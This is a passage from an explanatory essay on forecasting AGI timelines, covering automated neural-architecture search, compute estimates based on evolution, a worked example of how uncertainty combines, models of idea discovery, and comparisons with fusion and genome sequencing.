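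Nobody knows which case AGI resembles. The scores should help if AI advances through many small improvements, but they should be nearly useless until late in the search if AGI needs several deep ideas that achieve little separately. The example has 180 designs with exactly one wrong part for every fully correct design, so a search would probably find a near miss first, but this helps only if the test can recognize it.

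If a boom allows ten times as many tests in a blind search, the chance of success rises about tenfold, provided it was small to begin with. Computers can also avoid repeating tests by sharing a list of what they have tried. But a tenfold increase only raises a chance of one in a billion to one in 100 million, and no number of tests will succeed if the search space contains no sufficient design.

### Language models as designers

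Language models can now propose designs by writing code for new networks, so researchers no longer have to specify every option in advance. The best-known system of this kind is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. One language model proposes a design and writes the code, another trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for the next round.

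ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. When a text doubles in length, a transformer's work roughly quadruples, because every fragment draws on all the earlier ones. With linear attention, which goes back to a memory of fixed size, the work only doubles. The system tried to improve on DeltaNet, an existing design of this type, in three stages:

| Designs tested | Size of each network | Result |
|---|---|---|
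| 1,773 | 20 million adjustable numbers | 1,350 passed the tests against DeltaNet |
| About 150 of these | 340 million | 105 beat the existing designs |
| 5 of these | 1.3 billion | The best scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

For comparison, Mamba2, the strongest human design in the last test, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. The whole project used about 20,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $110,000 at roughly $5.50 an hour, the 2026 spot price for advanced chips. If the large laboratories spend $2 billion a year on new architectures, the low end of the rough calculation from data-center spending, they could pay for 18,000 such searches a year, so a lack of money is evidently not what keeps this method from finding AGI.

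The first version of the paper, from July 2025, compared the new designs to a famous surprise move by AlphaGo. It also claimed to have found the first scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of record-breaking designs had grown almost linearly with the number of experiments. The revised version keeps the graph of this growth, but its abstract no longer claims a law.

Critics of the first version objected that a straight line from one search is only a local trend. They were right, and the line is unsurprising, since the number of successes grows in proportion to the number of tests whenever a constant share of candidates meets a fixed standard. About three quarters of the small designs passed the tests against DeltaNet, so apparently many slightly better designs are close to it. A scaling law for discovery would be much more impressive if each success had raised the standard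 for the next.

Critics also suspected that the winners owed their scores to luck, and the results give this some support. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same test, so differences of half a point may not mean much. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search but only 0.29 on new ones. But some of what the system found is probably real, because when it turned its findings into general design rules and applied them to three other families of networks, all three improved, one of them by 2.05 points.

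The designs were not very original. Xu and colleagues gave the system about 150 notes from roughly 100 papers, then asked a language model to trace where each part of each design came from. In the 105 best designs, 48.6% of the ideas came from the papers, 44.8% from the system's earlier experiments and only 6.6% from neither. In the weaker designs, 10.4% came from neither, so the best designs were less original than the weaker ones. The best designs mostly rearranged familiar components, such as gates that control how much information passes through.

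### Later work in 2026

The next systems broadened the method or organized it better. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applied it to training data and learning algorithms as well as architecture, but its architecture search again started with about 150 notes on existing designs.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, set up a team of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra. Each copy reasoned from a description of a different scientific discipline and kept private notes on its work. A version of the UCB rule, which favors options with good results or few trials, determined which copy would propose the next experiment. The team tested 63 designs in 80 rounds. The best one adds a simple second memory to a recent form of DeltaNet. When the model predicts wrongly, it corrects the simple memory first, then uses the remaining error to correct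 the main one.

With 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, the new design beat the one it started from in every group of tests. Its accuracy on common-sense questions was 54.5%, up from 52.7%. But its lead in retrieving information from a text, which had helped it win the search, mostly disappeared. That lead was 21 points in the quick test that guided the search, four points when the researchers tested the same small network fully, and 0.4 points at the larger size. The tests were not identical, but the highest score in a search is usually due partly to luck.

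The experiment is also a small test of whether identical AI researchers converge on similar ideas. When Liu and colleagues removed the copies' different backgrounds, the team found its best design in round 22. With the backgrounds, it found a much better design in round 68. This suggests that different starting points keep the copies from settling too early, though the evidence is only one search with backgrounds and one without.

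### Did any of these systems find something fundamentally new?

Computer searches have so far stayed close to the leading approach. Liu and colleagues fixed most of the network in advance and allowed changes only to the memory component. All the winning designs learn by gradient descent to predict the next fragment of text, as today's LLMs do, and differ from earlier ones in how they store what they have read. This kind of engineering may make language models cheaper or slightly better.

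Better search methods may not fix this, because people still set the boundaries of the search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran a check like Li and Talwalkar's on systems in which language models improve computer programs. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. The first method asked a model for many programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

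A clever method can help, but usually not by much. In its own tests, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) found that random selection made the slowest progress, including on the problem of packing circles into a square. Gideoni and colleagues' comparison is compatible with this, since ShinkaEvolve also came first on that problem there, but by less than 0.2%.

Changing the problem helped far more. In one case, the goal was to lower a mathematical bound, and all the methods lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

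Architecture search has had the same limitation. In Li and Talwalkar's language test, every candidate was a recurrent network, an older kind with a fixed-size memory. The transformer was already two years old, but no design in the search space could access earlier words directly, so the search could not have found the transformer unless someone had changed the space.

In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and a space of variations before an ordinary search begins. This is a step toward automating the choice of where to search. A model that learned about AI from the existing literature will still tend to choose spaces near existing designs, unless it can abandon an approach as people do.

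### How much research AI systems do

Language models also do a growing share of ordinary AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. The figure warrants some caution because people still supervise this work and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The company has not found a sustained doubling in its speed of progress.

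These two findings are consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and at no cost, and the staff moved to the other 74%, the company could put 1.35 times as much effort into what remained. In the research formula that Cunningham and colleagues applied to AI in September 2026, this would speed up progress by only 16% if λ is 0.5. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work if nobody duplicated anything, and three quarters if λ is 0.5. The actual gain is probably smaller, since supervising Claude takes time.

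Research also includes deciding what a result means and whether it was worth getting. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one paper with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and laboratories have released stronger models since. Still, the agents failed at judging results, the part of research that matters most for finding a new architecture.

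If AI systems keep improving at engineering faster than at judging ideas, they will shorten the development of a known design more than the search for an unknown one. They could still help the search considerably, because a researcher with an odd idea could have a working version within hours, without persuading a team of programmers to build it.

### Repeating evolution

Evolution's search by random variation and selection produced general intelligence in the human brain without anybody understanding intelligence. A laboratory with enough compute might be able to do the same. The compute needed to repeat evolution would then be an outer bound on the compute needed for AGI.

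In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, estimated how much computation this would take. She assumed that the average animal among our ancestors had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. If each nervous system performed a few thousand calculations per second, together they would have performed about 10^41 calculations, or FLOP, in a billion years.

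The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Evolution therefore used about 2 × 10^14 times as much. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, laboratories will close the gap in

log(2 × 10^14) / log(5) = 20.5 years

This puts the bound in the late 2040s. But budgets are unlikely to keep rising fast enough for 20 years. In 2019, 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million, so a run of 10^41 FLOP would have cost $10^24, or more than eight billion years of the world's current output. If budgets level off and computing per dollar keeps growing, at 40% a year for example, the wait is nearly a century.

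| What a laboratory would have to run | FLOP | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10^24 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with 1,000 times the compute | 10^27 | 0.4 | 2 |
| A million training runs of the largest known size | 5 × 10^32 | 9 | 41 |
| All the nervous systems in evolution | 10^41 | 20 | 98 |
| The same, with 1,000 times the compute | 10^44 | 25 | 118 |

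The first two rows correspond to another of Cotra's estimates, which starts from how much computation a brain does as a person grows up. She multiplied this by about 1,000 because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. She gave the estimate a weight of only 5%, partly because several companies could already have afforded a training run of that size and none had produced AGI.

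*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* answers that an algorithm can't be run until someone discovers it. The paper assumes that the brain learns by a method fundamentally different from deep learning, and that people will eventually understand it. On those assumptions, it gives a more than 25% chance that large, widely used systems would follow in under ten years. Developers might need only one or two full-length training runs, plus many small experiments. The right idea could therefore reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10^17 compared with repeating evolution.

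### Could a simulated evolution work?

The estimate of 10^41 may be much too low because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012. Whether intelligence appears on one in ten planets like Earth or one in 10^1000, everyone who asks will see that it appeared on theirs. If the true figure is one in a million, a laboratory should expect to simulate about a million histories. This raises the computation required to 10^47 FLOP and adds nine years at fivefold annual growth. If it is one in 10^1000, no computer will ever be large enough.

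Shulman and Bostrom concluded that these selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". Octopuses, crows and elephants also evolved considerable intelligence, and people would have existed to ask the question even if those animals had not evolved it. Their intelligence is therefore reasonable evidence that evolution can turn simple nervous systems into clever ones fairly easily. It is weaker evidence of how easily the first nervous systems evolved, because these animals inherited theirs from distant ancestors they share with us, or of how easily evolution can take the last step to human abilities, which none of them took.

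Cotra's figure also covers only what nervous systems compute. A computer would also have to simulate the animals' bodies and a world in which intelligence helped them survive and reproduce. If this takes 1,000 times as much compute as simulating the brains, the bound moves later by about four years at fivefold annual growth in compute, or about 20 years at 40%. A crude world would take less compute, but the animals might then evolve to exploit its simplifications instead of becoming intelligent.

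Evolution also runs one generation at a time. More chips allow a larger population, but the next generation cannot begin until the current one has lived and reproduced. If evolution needs a billion generations and each takes one second to simulate, the run lasts 32 years. If each takes a minute, it lasts 1,900 years. Researchers would have to reach the same result in far fewer generations.

A computer search might need less compute than evolution did, because most of evolution's compute went to animals under little pressure to become cleverer, while a laboratory could select for intelligence throughout. But if evolution was as broad a search as Benson-Tilsen believes, shortcuts may remove the variety that made it work. A first attempt would most likely produce nothing interesting, or simulated creatures that improve a little and then stop. Researchers would then have to work out which features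 of the real world they had left out, and they could not do that by running the same program on more chips.

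## Putting speedup and remaining search together, and why the answers spread so widely

The wait for a sufficient design is the remaining search divided by the speedup. Nobody knows either number, so a forecaster has to divide one range by another. The following example uses round numbers only to illustrate this.

### A worked example

Suppose our central estimates are that the search would take 30 years without the boom and that the boom doubles the search rate. Suppose there is also an 80% chance that the search would take between 6 and 150 years without the boom, and an 80% chance that the speedup is between 1 and 4. Each range leaves a 10% chance of a lower value and a 10% chance of a higher one. Published estimates differ by even more than the range for the search. Lindy's law gave a median of nine years for another breakthrough as large as the transformer, while Davidson's preferred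 inputs gave 369 years for AGI.

The middle estimate is 15 years, which is a 30-year search divided by a speedup of 2. Dividing 6 years by 4 and 150 years by 1 would give a range of 1.5 to 150 years, but that is too wide, because each end requires two unlikely things to happen together. If the chance of a search shorter than six years is 10%, and the chance of a speedup above 4 is also 10%, the chance of both is 1%.

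The right range is easier to work out in doublings. The search could be five times longer than 30 years or five times shorter, and a factor of five is 2.32 doublings. The speedup could be off by a factor of two, which is one doubling. We assume that each quantity follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, which statisticians call a log-normal distribution. We also assume that the two are independent, so that learning one would reveal nothing about the other. Independent errors sometimes add up and sometimes cancel, so they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

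√(2.32² + 1²) = 2.53 doublings

This is a factor of about 5.8, so dividing and multiplying 15 years by it gives an 80% range of about 2.6 to 87 years.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the size of the search. The squares under the root are 5.4 for the size and 1 for the speedup, so the size accounts for 5.4/6.4, or 84%, of the variance. The table shows how much a forecaster would gain by learning one of the two numbers exactly.

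| What the forecaster knows | 80% range for the wait |
|---|---|
| Neither number | 2.6–87 years |
| The speedup is exactly 2 | 3–75 years |
| The remaining search is exactly 30 years | 7.5–30 years |

Knowing exactly how the boom affects research would therefore hardly narrow the forecast. In this example, the boom still raises the chance of finding a design within ten years from 19% to 38%, and within five years from 8% to 21%.

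The 30 years have to be years of research at the pace before the boom. Someone who expects a design in 15 years based on the present pace has already counted the boom, and dividing by two would count it twice.

The most doubtful assumption is that the speedup and the length of the remaining search are independent. If AGI needs something far from today's language models, the search is probably long, and the boom probably does little to shorten it because most newcomers work on language models. Long searches would then tend to go with small speedups. With a moderately strong correlation of −0.5 between the two, measured in doublings, the 80% range widens to 1.9–116 years.

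### Booms that end or miss

The example also assumes that the boom lasts until somebody finds the design. The next table keeps the speedup at 2 and varies how long the boom lasts.

| Remaining search at the old rate | No boom | Boom lasts 5 years | Boom lasts 15 years | Boom lasts until the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 years | 30 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 150 years | 150 | 145 | 135 | 75 |

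In the middle row, five years at double the rate complete ten years of the search. The other 20 take 20 years at the old rate, so the total is 25 years rather than 15. If a boom ends before the search does, it saves the boom's length multiplied by (the speedup minus one), however long the search is. A short boom can therefore halve a short search but barely affects a long one. A boom at double the rate would have to last 75 years to halve the 150-year search.

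An AI winter after the boom could cancel the gain. A search that would take 30 years at the old rate still takes 30 if the rate doubles for five years, falls to half the old rate for ten and then recovers. The boom completes ten years' worth of the search and the winter completes five, which leaves 15 years of searching at the old rate.

A boom that never reaches the right part of the search space also saves no time. If the boom speeds up half the possible routes to AGI, and each half is equally likely to contain the sufficient design, the chance of finding it within ten years is halfway between 19% and 38%, or about 29%. The chance would be lower if the boom drew people away from the neglected half.

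### What undiscovered ideas might look like

The size of the search depends partly on how rare good designs are, and economists have built models of discovery around this. In Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), researchers draw new techniques at random from a probability distribution, and industry uses only the best one drawn so far. Each improvement on the best technique makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up the same growth takes more and more researchers. Kortum wanted to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

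Charles Jones, who also devised the formula with λ and φ, extended the idea in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), which explains that the chance that the next draw beats all K earlier ones is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. In his example, if Palo Alto's climate is stable and K days have passed, today is as likely as any other day to be the hottest. Lindy's law therefore applies to designs as well as years, so researchers who have tried 1,000 designs have an even chance of finding a new best one among the next 1,000.

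The rule predicts how often records fall but not by how much. It holds even when there is a limit to how good a design can be. Variants of today's language models could therefore keep setting records while approaching a limit too low for AGI.

How much each record improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly designs become rarer as their quality rises. In a Pareto distribution, the long-tailed curve from the Median Group's model, the share of designs above a level x falls as 1/x^β. If β (beta) is 1, half of the designs that reach any level also reach twice that level. If β is 3, one in eight does. In an exponential distribution, each equal step up in quality cuts the number of designs by the same factor. The normal distribution, or bell curve, thins out faster, and the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, thins out faster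 still.

Suppose researchers have tried 1,000 designs, only one in 1,000 possible designs is at least as good as the best so far, and AGI needs a design twice as good. The table applies Jones's distributions to this case. For the normal distribution, "twice as good" means twice as far above the average design.

| Distribution | How many times as good the typical best becomes with ten times the designs | Further designs needed, on average, for AGI | Ingredients needed, starting from 10 |
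|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, β = 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 11 |
| Pareto, β = 3 | 2.2 | 8,000 | 13 |
| Exponential | 1.3 | 1 million | 20 |
| Normal | 1.2 | 3 billion | 32 |
| Gompertz | 1.1 | 5 × 10^26 | 89 |

A boom that multiplies the number of designs by ten would be enough to reach AGI in the first two rows but would barely help in the last two. Nobody can tell from the first 1,000 designs which row applies, because we can learn very little from ordinary designs about those that occur once in a billion.

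Kortum could narrow the choice of tail for the economy as a whole. If the number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, productivity grows steadily only when the tail resembles a Pareto distribution. For example, draws that grow by 6% a year with a β of 3 give productivity growth of 2% a year. With an exponential tail, productivity growth would slowly fall toward zero.

Jones found another explanation, which is the reason for the table's last column. If ideas are recipes that either include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give about 1,000 and 20 give about a million. With an exponential tail, researchers who can judge every recipe then need only twice as many ingredients to succeed. If the number of ingredients grows steadily, thin tails such as the exponential or the normal can also produce steady growth.

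The two models predict different trends in the number of valuable ideas. In Kortum's, each valuable idea brings a proportional gain, so a constant number per year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model with a thin tail, each gain is small, so the number has to rise. Jones reports that patents, breakthrough patents and scientific papers have all risen substantially, which supports his version. Kortum started from the observation that patenting was roughly flat, so which model the evidence favors depends on the period. Both results are weak evidence about AI designs, which make up a tiny part of the technology these data cover.

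For AI, the difference between the last two columns may matter more than the choice of row. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected to an early version of the recipe argument by saying that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream. A person can tell that chicken ice cream is a bad idea without making it, but the computer searches for new architectures had to train each candidate to find out whether it was any good. Someone with good research taste can reject most combinations of known ideas without testing them, which moves the search closer to the last column. If every combination needs its own training run, the search stays in the second-to-last column and, with a normal tail, takes three billion runs.

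### Two goals that depended on money

Like AGI, fusion power is a goal whose date has seemed to depend on how much a government or an industry would pay. Nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, could provide electricity if engineers could keep a gas hot and dense enough for long enough. In 1976 the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* set out five possible speeds for getting there. The table gives their dates and costs.

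| Pace of the program | First demonstration power plant | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Research at a constant, arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total |
| Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The plan treats the remaining work much like the remaining search in the worked example. The work costs about $15 billion at each of the three middle speeds, so spending the money faster finishes it sooner. The fastest program is less efficient. If the accelerated program took 15 years from 1978 and the fastest took 12, the fastest would have spent about 70% more per year to work 25% faster. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, close to the estimates from software research.

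In the plan, funding evidently mattered more than luck. At the aggressive pace, good scientific results would have brought the plant forward from 1998 to 1995, and poor ones would have delayed it until 2005. Depending on the level of funding, the plant could have come anywhere from 1990 to 2005, or never. In the worked example for AGI, by contrast, the size of the search causes most of the uncertainty.

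The government never tested the plan. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reports that the administration chose a slower pace with smaller budgets. A 1980 law set 2000 as the target for a demonstration plant, but Congress did not provide the money. The aggressive plan called for $755 million in 1982, in 1978 dollars, and the program received about $320 million. From 1978 to 1998 the program received about $4.5 billion by Rowberg's adjustment for inflation, or 29% of the $15.5 billion the aggressive plan required. At that average rate, spending the full amount would take about 72 years, until roughly 2050.

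Meanwhile, the forecast dates for fusion moved later. In 1967 a congressional committee expected scientists to show within 10 or 11 years that fusion was feasible. In 1976 the aggressive plan put a demonstration plant 22 years off, and by 1984 officials were telling Congress that practical fusion power would take another 40 to 50 years. Lower funding explains part of this, but nobody can say how much, because the plan might also have failed with full funding. The history of fusion is therefore weak evidence both that fusion lacked only money and that experts always promise too much.

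The cuts also affected which ideas survived. The 1976 plan had set aside money for several alternatives to the tokamak, the ring-shaped magnetic device that looked most promising. When funding leveled off in the early 1980s, the Department of Energy had to shut down a large facility for testing the magnetic mirror, one of the main alternatives. In 1995 Congress cut the budget again and told the department to put more effort into alternatives. A bust in AI could have a similar effect if laboratories protect the language models that bring in revenue and close their more speculative projects.

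The Human Genome Project, which set out to sequence all human DNA, went much better. In 1990 Congress expected it to cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. It finished two and a half years early, in April 2003, and cost $2.7 billion at the same prices, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, which managed much of the American work. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* adds that scientists revised their first five-year plan after three years because progress had been unexpectedly fast.

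The planners of the Human Genome Project knew roughly how many letters they had to read, could already read short pieces, and could measure the cost per letter. They also had a definition of success, which NHGRI's *2003* gives as at most one error in 10,000 letters and a nearly continuous sequence, with small gaps where the technology could not yet reach. New machines made the work faster, but finishing it did not require discovering an unknown principle, so almost any increase in money or efficiency brought the end closer.

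Developing AGI resembles sequencing the human genome if larger versions of today's models are enough, or if someone has already found the right design and developers only need to scale it up. If AGI needs a new architecture, fusion is the closer comparison, though even fusion was easier to forecast. Physicists knew from the Sun that fusion works, and they could measure progress by the ratio of the power a reaction produced to the power needed to heat the gas. By 2000 the best ratio was about 0.6, and a power plant needed more than 10. The brain also shows that general intelligence is possible, but AGI has no similar measure of progress.

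Fusion also shows how progress on a good measure can mislead. The power produced in tokamaks rose nearly a trillionfold in about 30 years. Yet Rowberg expected the remaining engineering problems to be as hard as proving the science, and thought a definite answer about a power plant might take several more decades. Rising AI benchmark scores in 2026 could mislead in the same way if the tasks AI systems still fail are the hard part.

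Money is the clearest difference in AI's favor, because AI laboratories have received the kind of budget that fusion researchers only planned for. But two famous projects are a poor sample, and governments rarely publish careful comparisons of funding levels for forgotten projects.

### Why the size stays unknown

With enough examples, forecasters could learn how long searches for AGI take, but nobody has completed one, so Davidson had to use mathematical conjectures and other technologies instead. Even one completed search would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose another civilization's search took 30 years, with constant effort and a constant chance of success each year. We could then say with 80% confidence only that the average search of this kind takes between 13 and 285 years, because that civilization might have been very lucky or unlucky. Ten civilizations whose searches averaged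 30 years would narrow the range to between 21 and 48 years.

A measure of the remaining distance to AGI would make up for the lack of examples, as it did for sequencing the genome. Benchmark scores and lists of missing ideas cannot provide that measure, because raising a score from 60% to 80%, or finding the next idea on the list, might take two months or decades.

Researchers may also fail to recognize the decisive step when someone takes it, as they did with backpropagation, so the search could be over without anyone knowing. If success depends on a single insight, a laboratory one year away from it may look the same as one 50 years away, because neither has produced results.

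These problems explain why experts who follow the same news can disagree by a factor of 50 without any of them making an obvious mistake. In most fields, such experts gradually come to agree as results are repeated. Here the main result so far is that AGI does not exist, which is consistent with a remaining search of either six years or 150.

### What would change the estimate

Years of failure alone would change the estimated wait surprisingly little. In the worked example, with the speedup fixed at 2, the median wait starts at 15 years. If five years pass without a sufficient design or other news, the median remaining wait is still about 15 years. After ten such years, it is about 18. The failures rule out the shortest searches, which lengthens the estimate by about as much as the researchers' work in the meantime shortens it.

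Other evidence can move the estimate further. Its strength depends on how much more likely we would be to see it if the search were shorter than 30 years than if it were longer. The next table shows the effect on the example, again with a lasting speedup of 2 except in the last two rows.

| New information | New median wait |
|---|---|
| Evidence 1.2 times as likely if the search is short | 13 years |
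| Evidence twice as likely if the search is short | 10 years |
| Evidence five times as likely if the search is short | 8 years |
| Evidence twice as likely if the search is long | 22 years |
| Evidence five times as likely if the search is long | 29 years |
| The speedup is really 4 | 7.5 years |
| The speedup is really 1 | 30 years |

Assigning an observation to a row takes judgment. Another record on a benchmark with clear answers probably belongs in the first row, since people on both sides now expect such records. A language model that solved unfamiliar games with much less supporting software would be stronger evidence, perhaps enough for the second row.

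The third row would apply if a model did something that sceptics have said language models cannot do. A good candidate is a model that joins an office, learns the work over several months as a new employee would, and keeps what it has learned without help from its developers. If a fairly small change to today's models made this possible, one of the most plausible missing ideas would have been a small one. Even after this observation, the strongest single one on the list, the 80% range would still run from about 2 to 29 years.

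AI systems that could judge research would change both the speedup and the estimate of the remaining search. Suppose a larger repeat of the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues found that the original authors accepted most of the AI agents' results, and suppose this finding is twice as likely if the search is short as if it is long. If the ability to judge research also raised the speedup to 4, the median wait would fall to five years.

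The effects of bad news could combine in the same way. Laboratories might keep increasing compute for two or three years while the models barely improve on messy, open-ended work. That result might be twice as likely in a long search as in a short one, and it could also frighten investors. If the boom then ended five years after it began, the median wait would rise from 15 to about 40 years.

Laboratories could reduce the uncertainty about the speedup by publishing how many researchers and how much compute they devote to designs other than language models. If the number of researchers in that area had only doubled, the speedup would be 1.4 (with λ at 0.5), and the median wait for a new architecture would be 21 years instead of 15. If the number had not grown at all, the median wait would be 30 years.

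The most informative result would be a new architecture that beats the transformer on a few chips and keeps improving predictably as it grows. It would also have to do what language models cannot, since a more efficient language model would not end the search. But if it learned from experience as efficiently as a person at every size developers tried, most of the uncertainty about the search would disappear. The date of AGI would then depend mainly on how much compute the design needs and how fast companies can build that compute, which are much easier to forecast.
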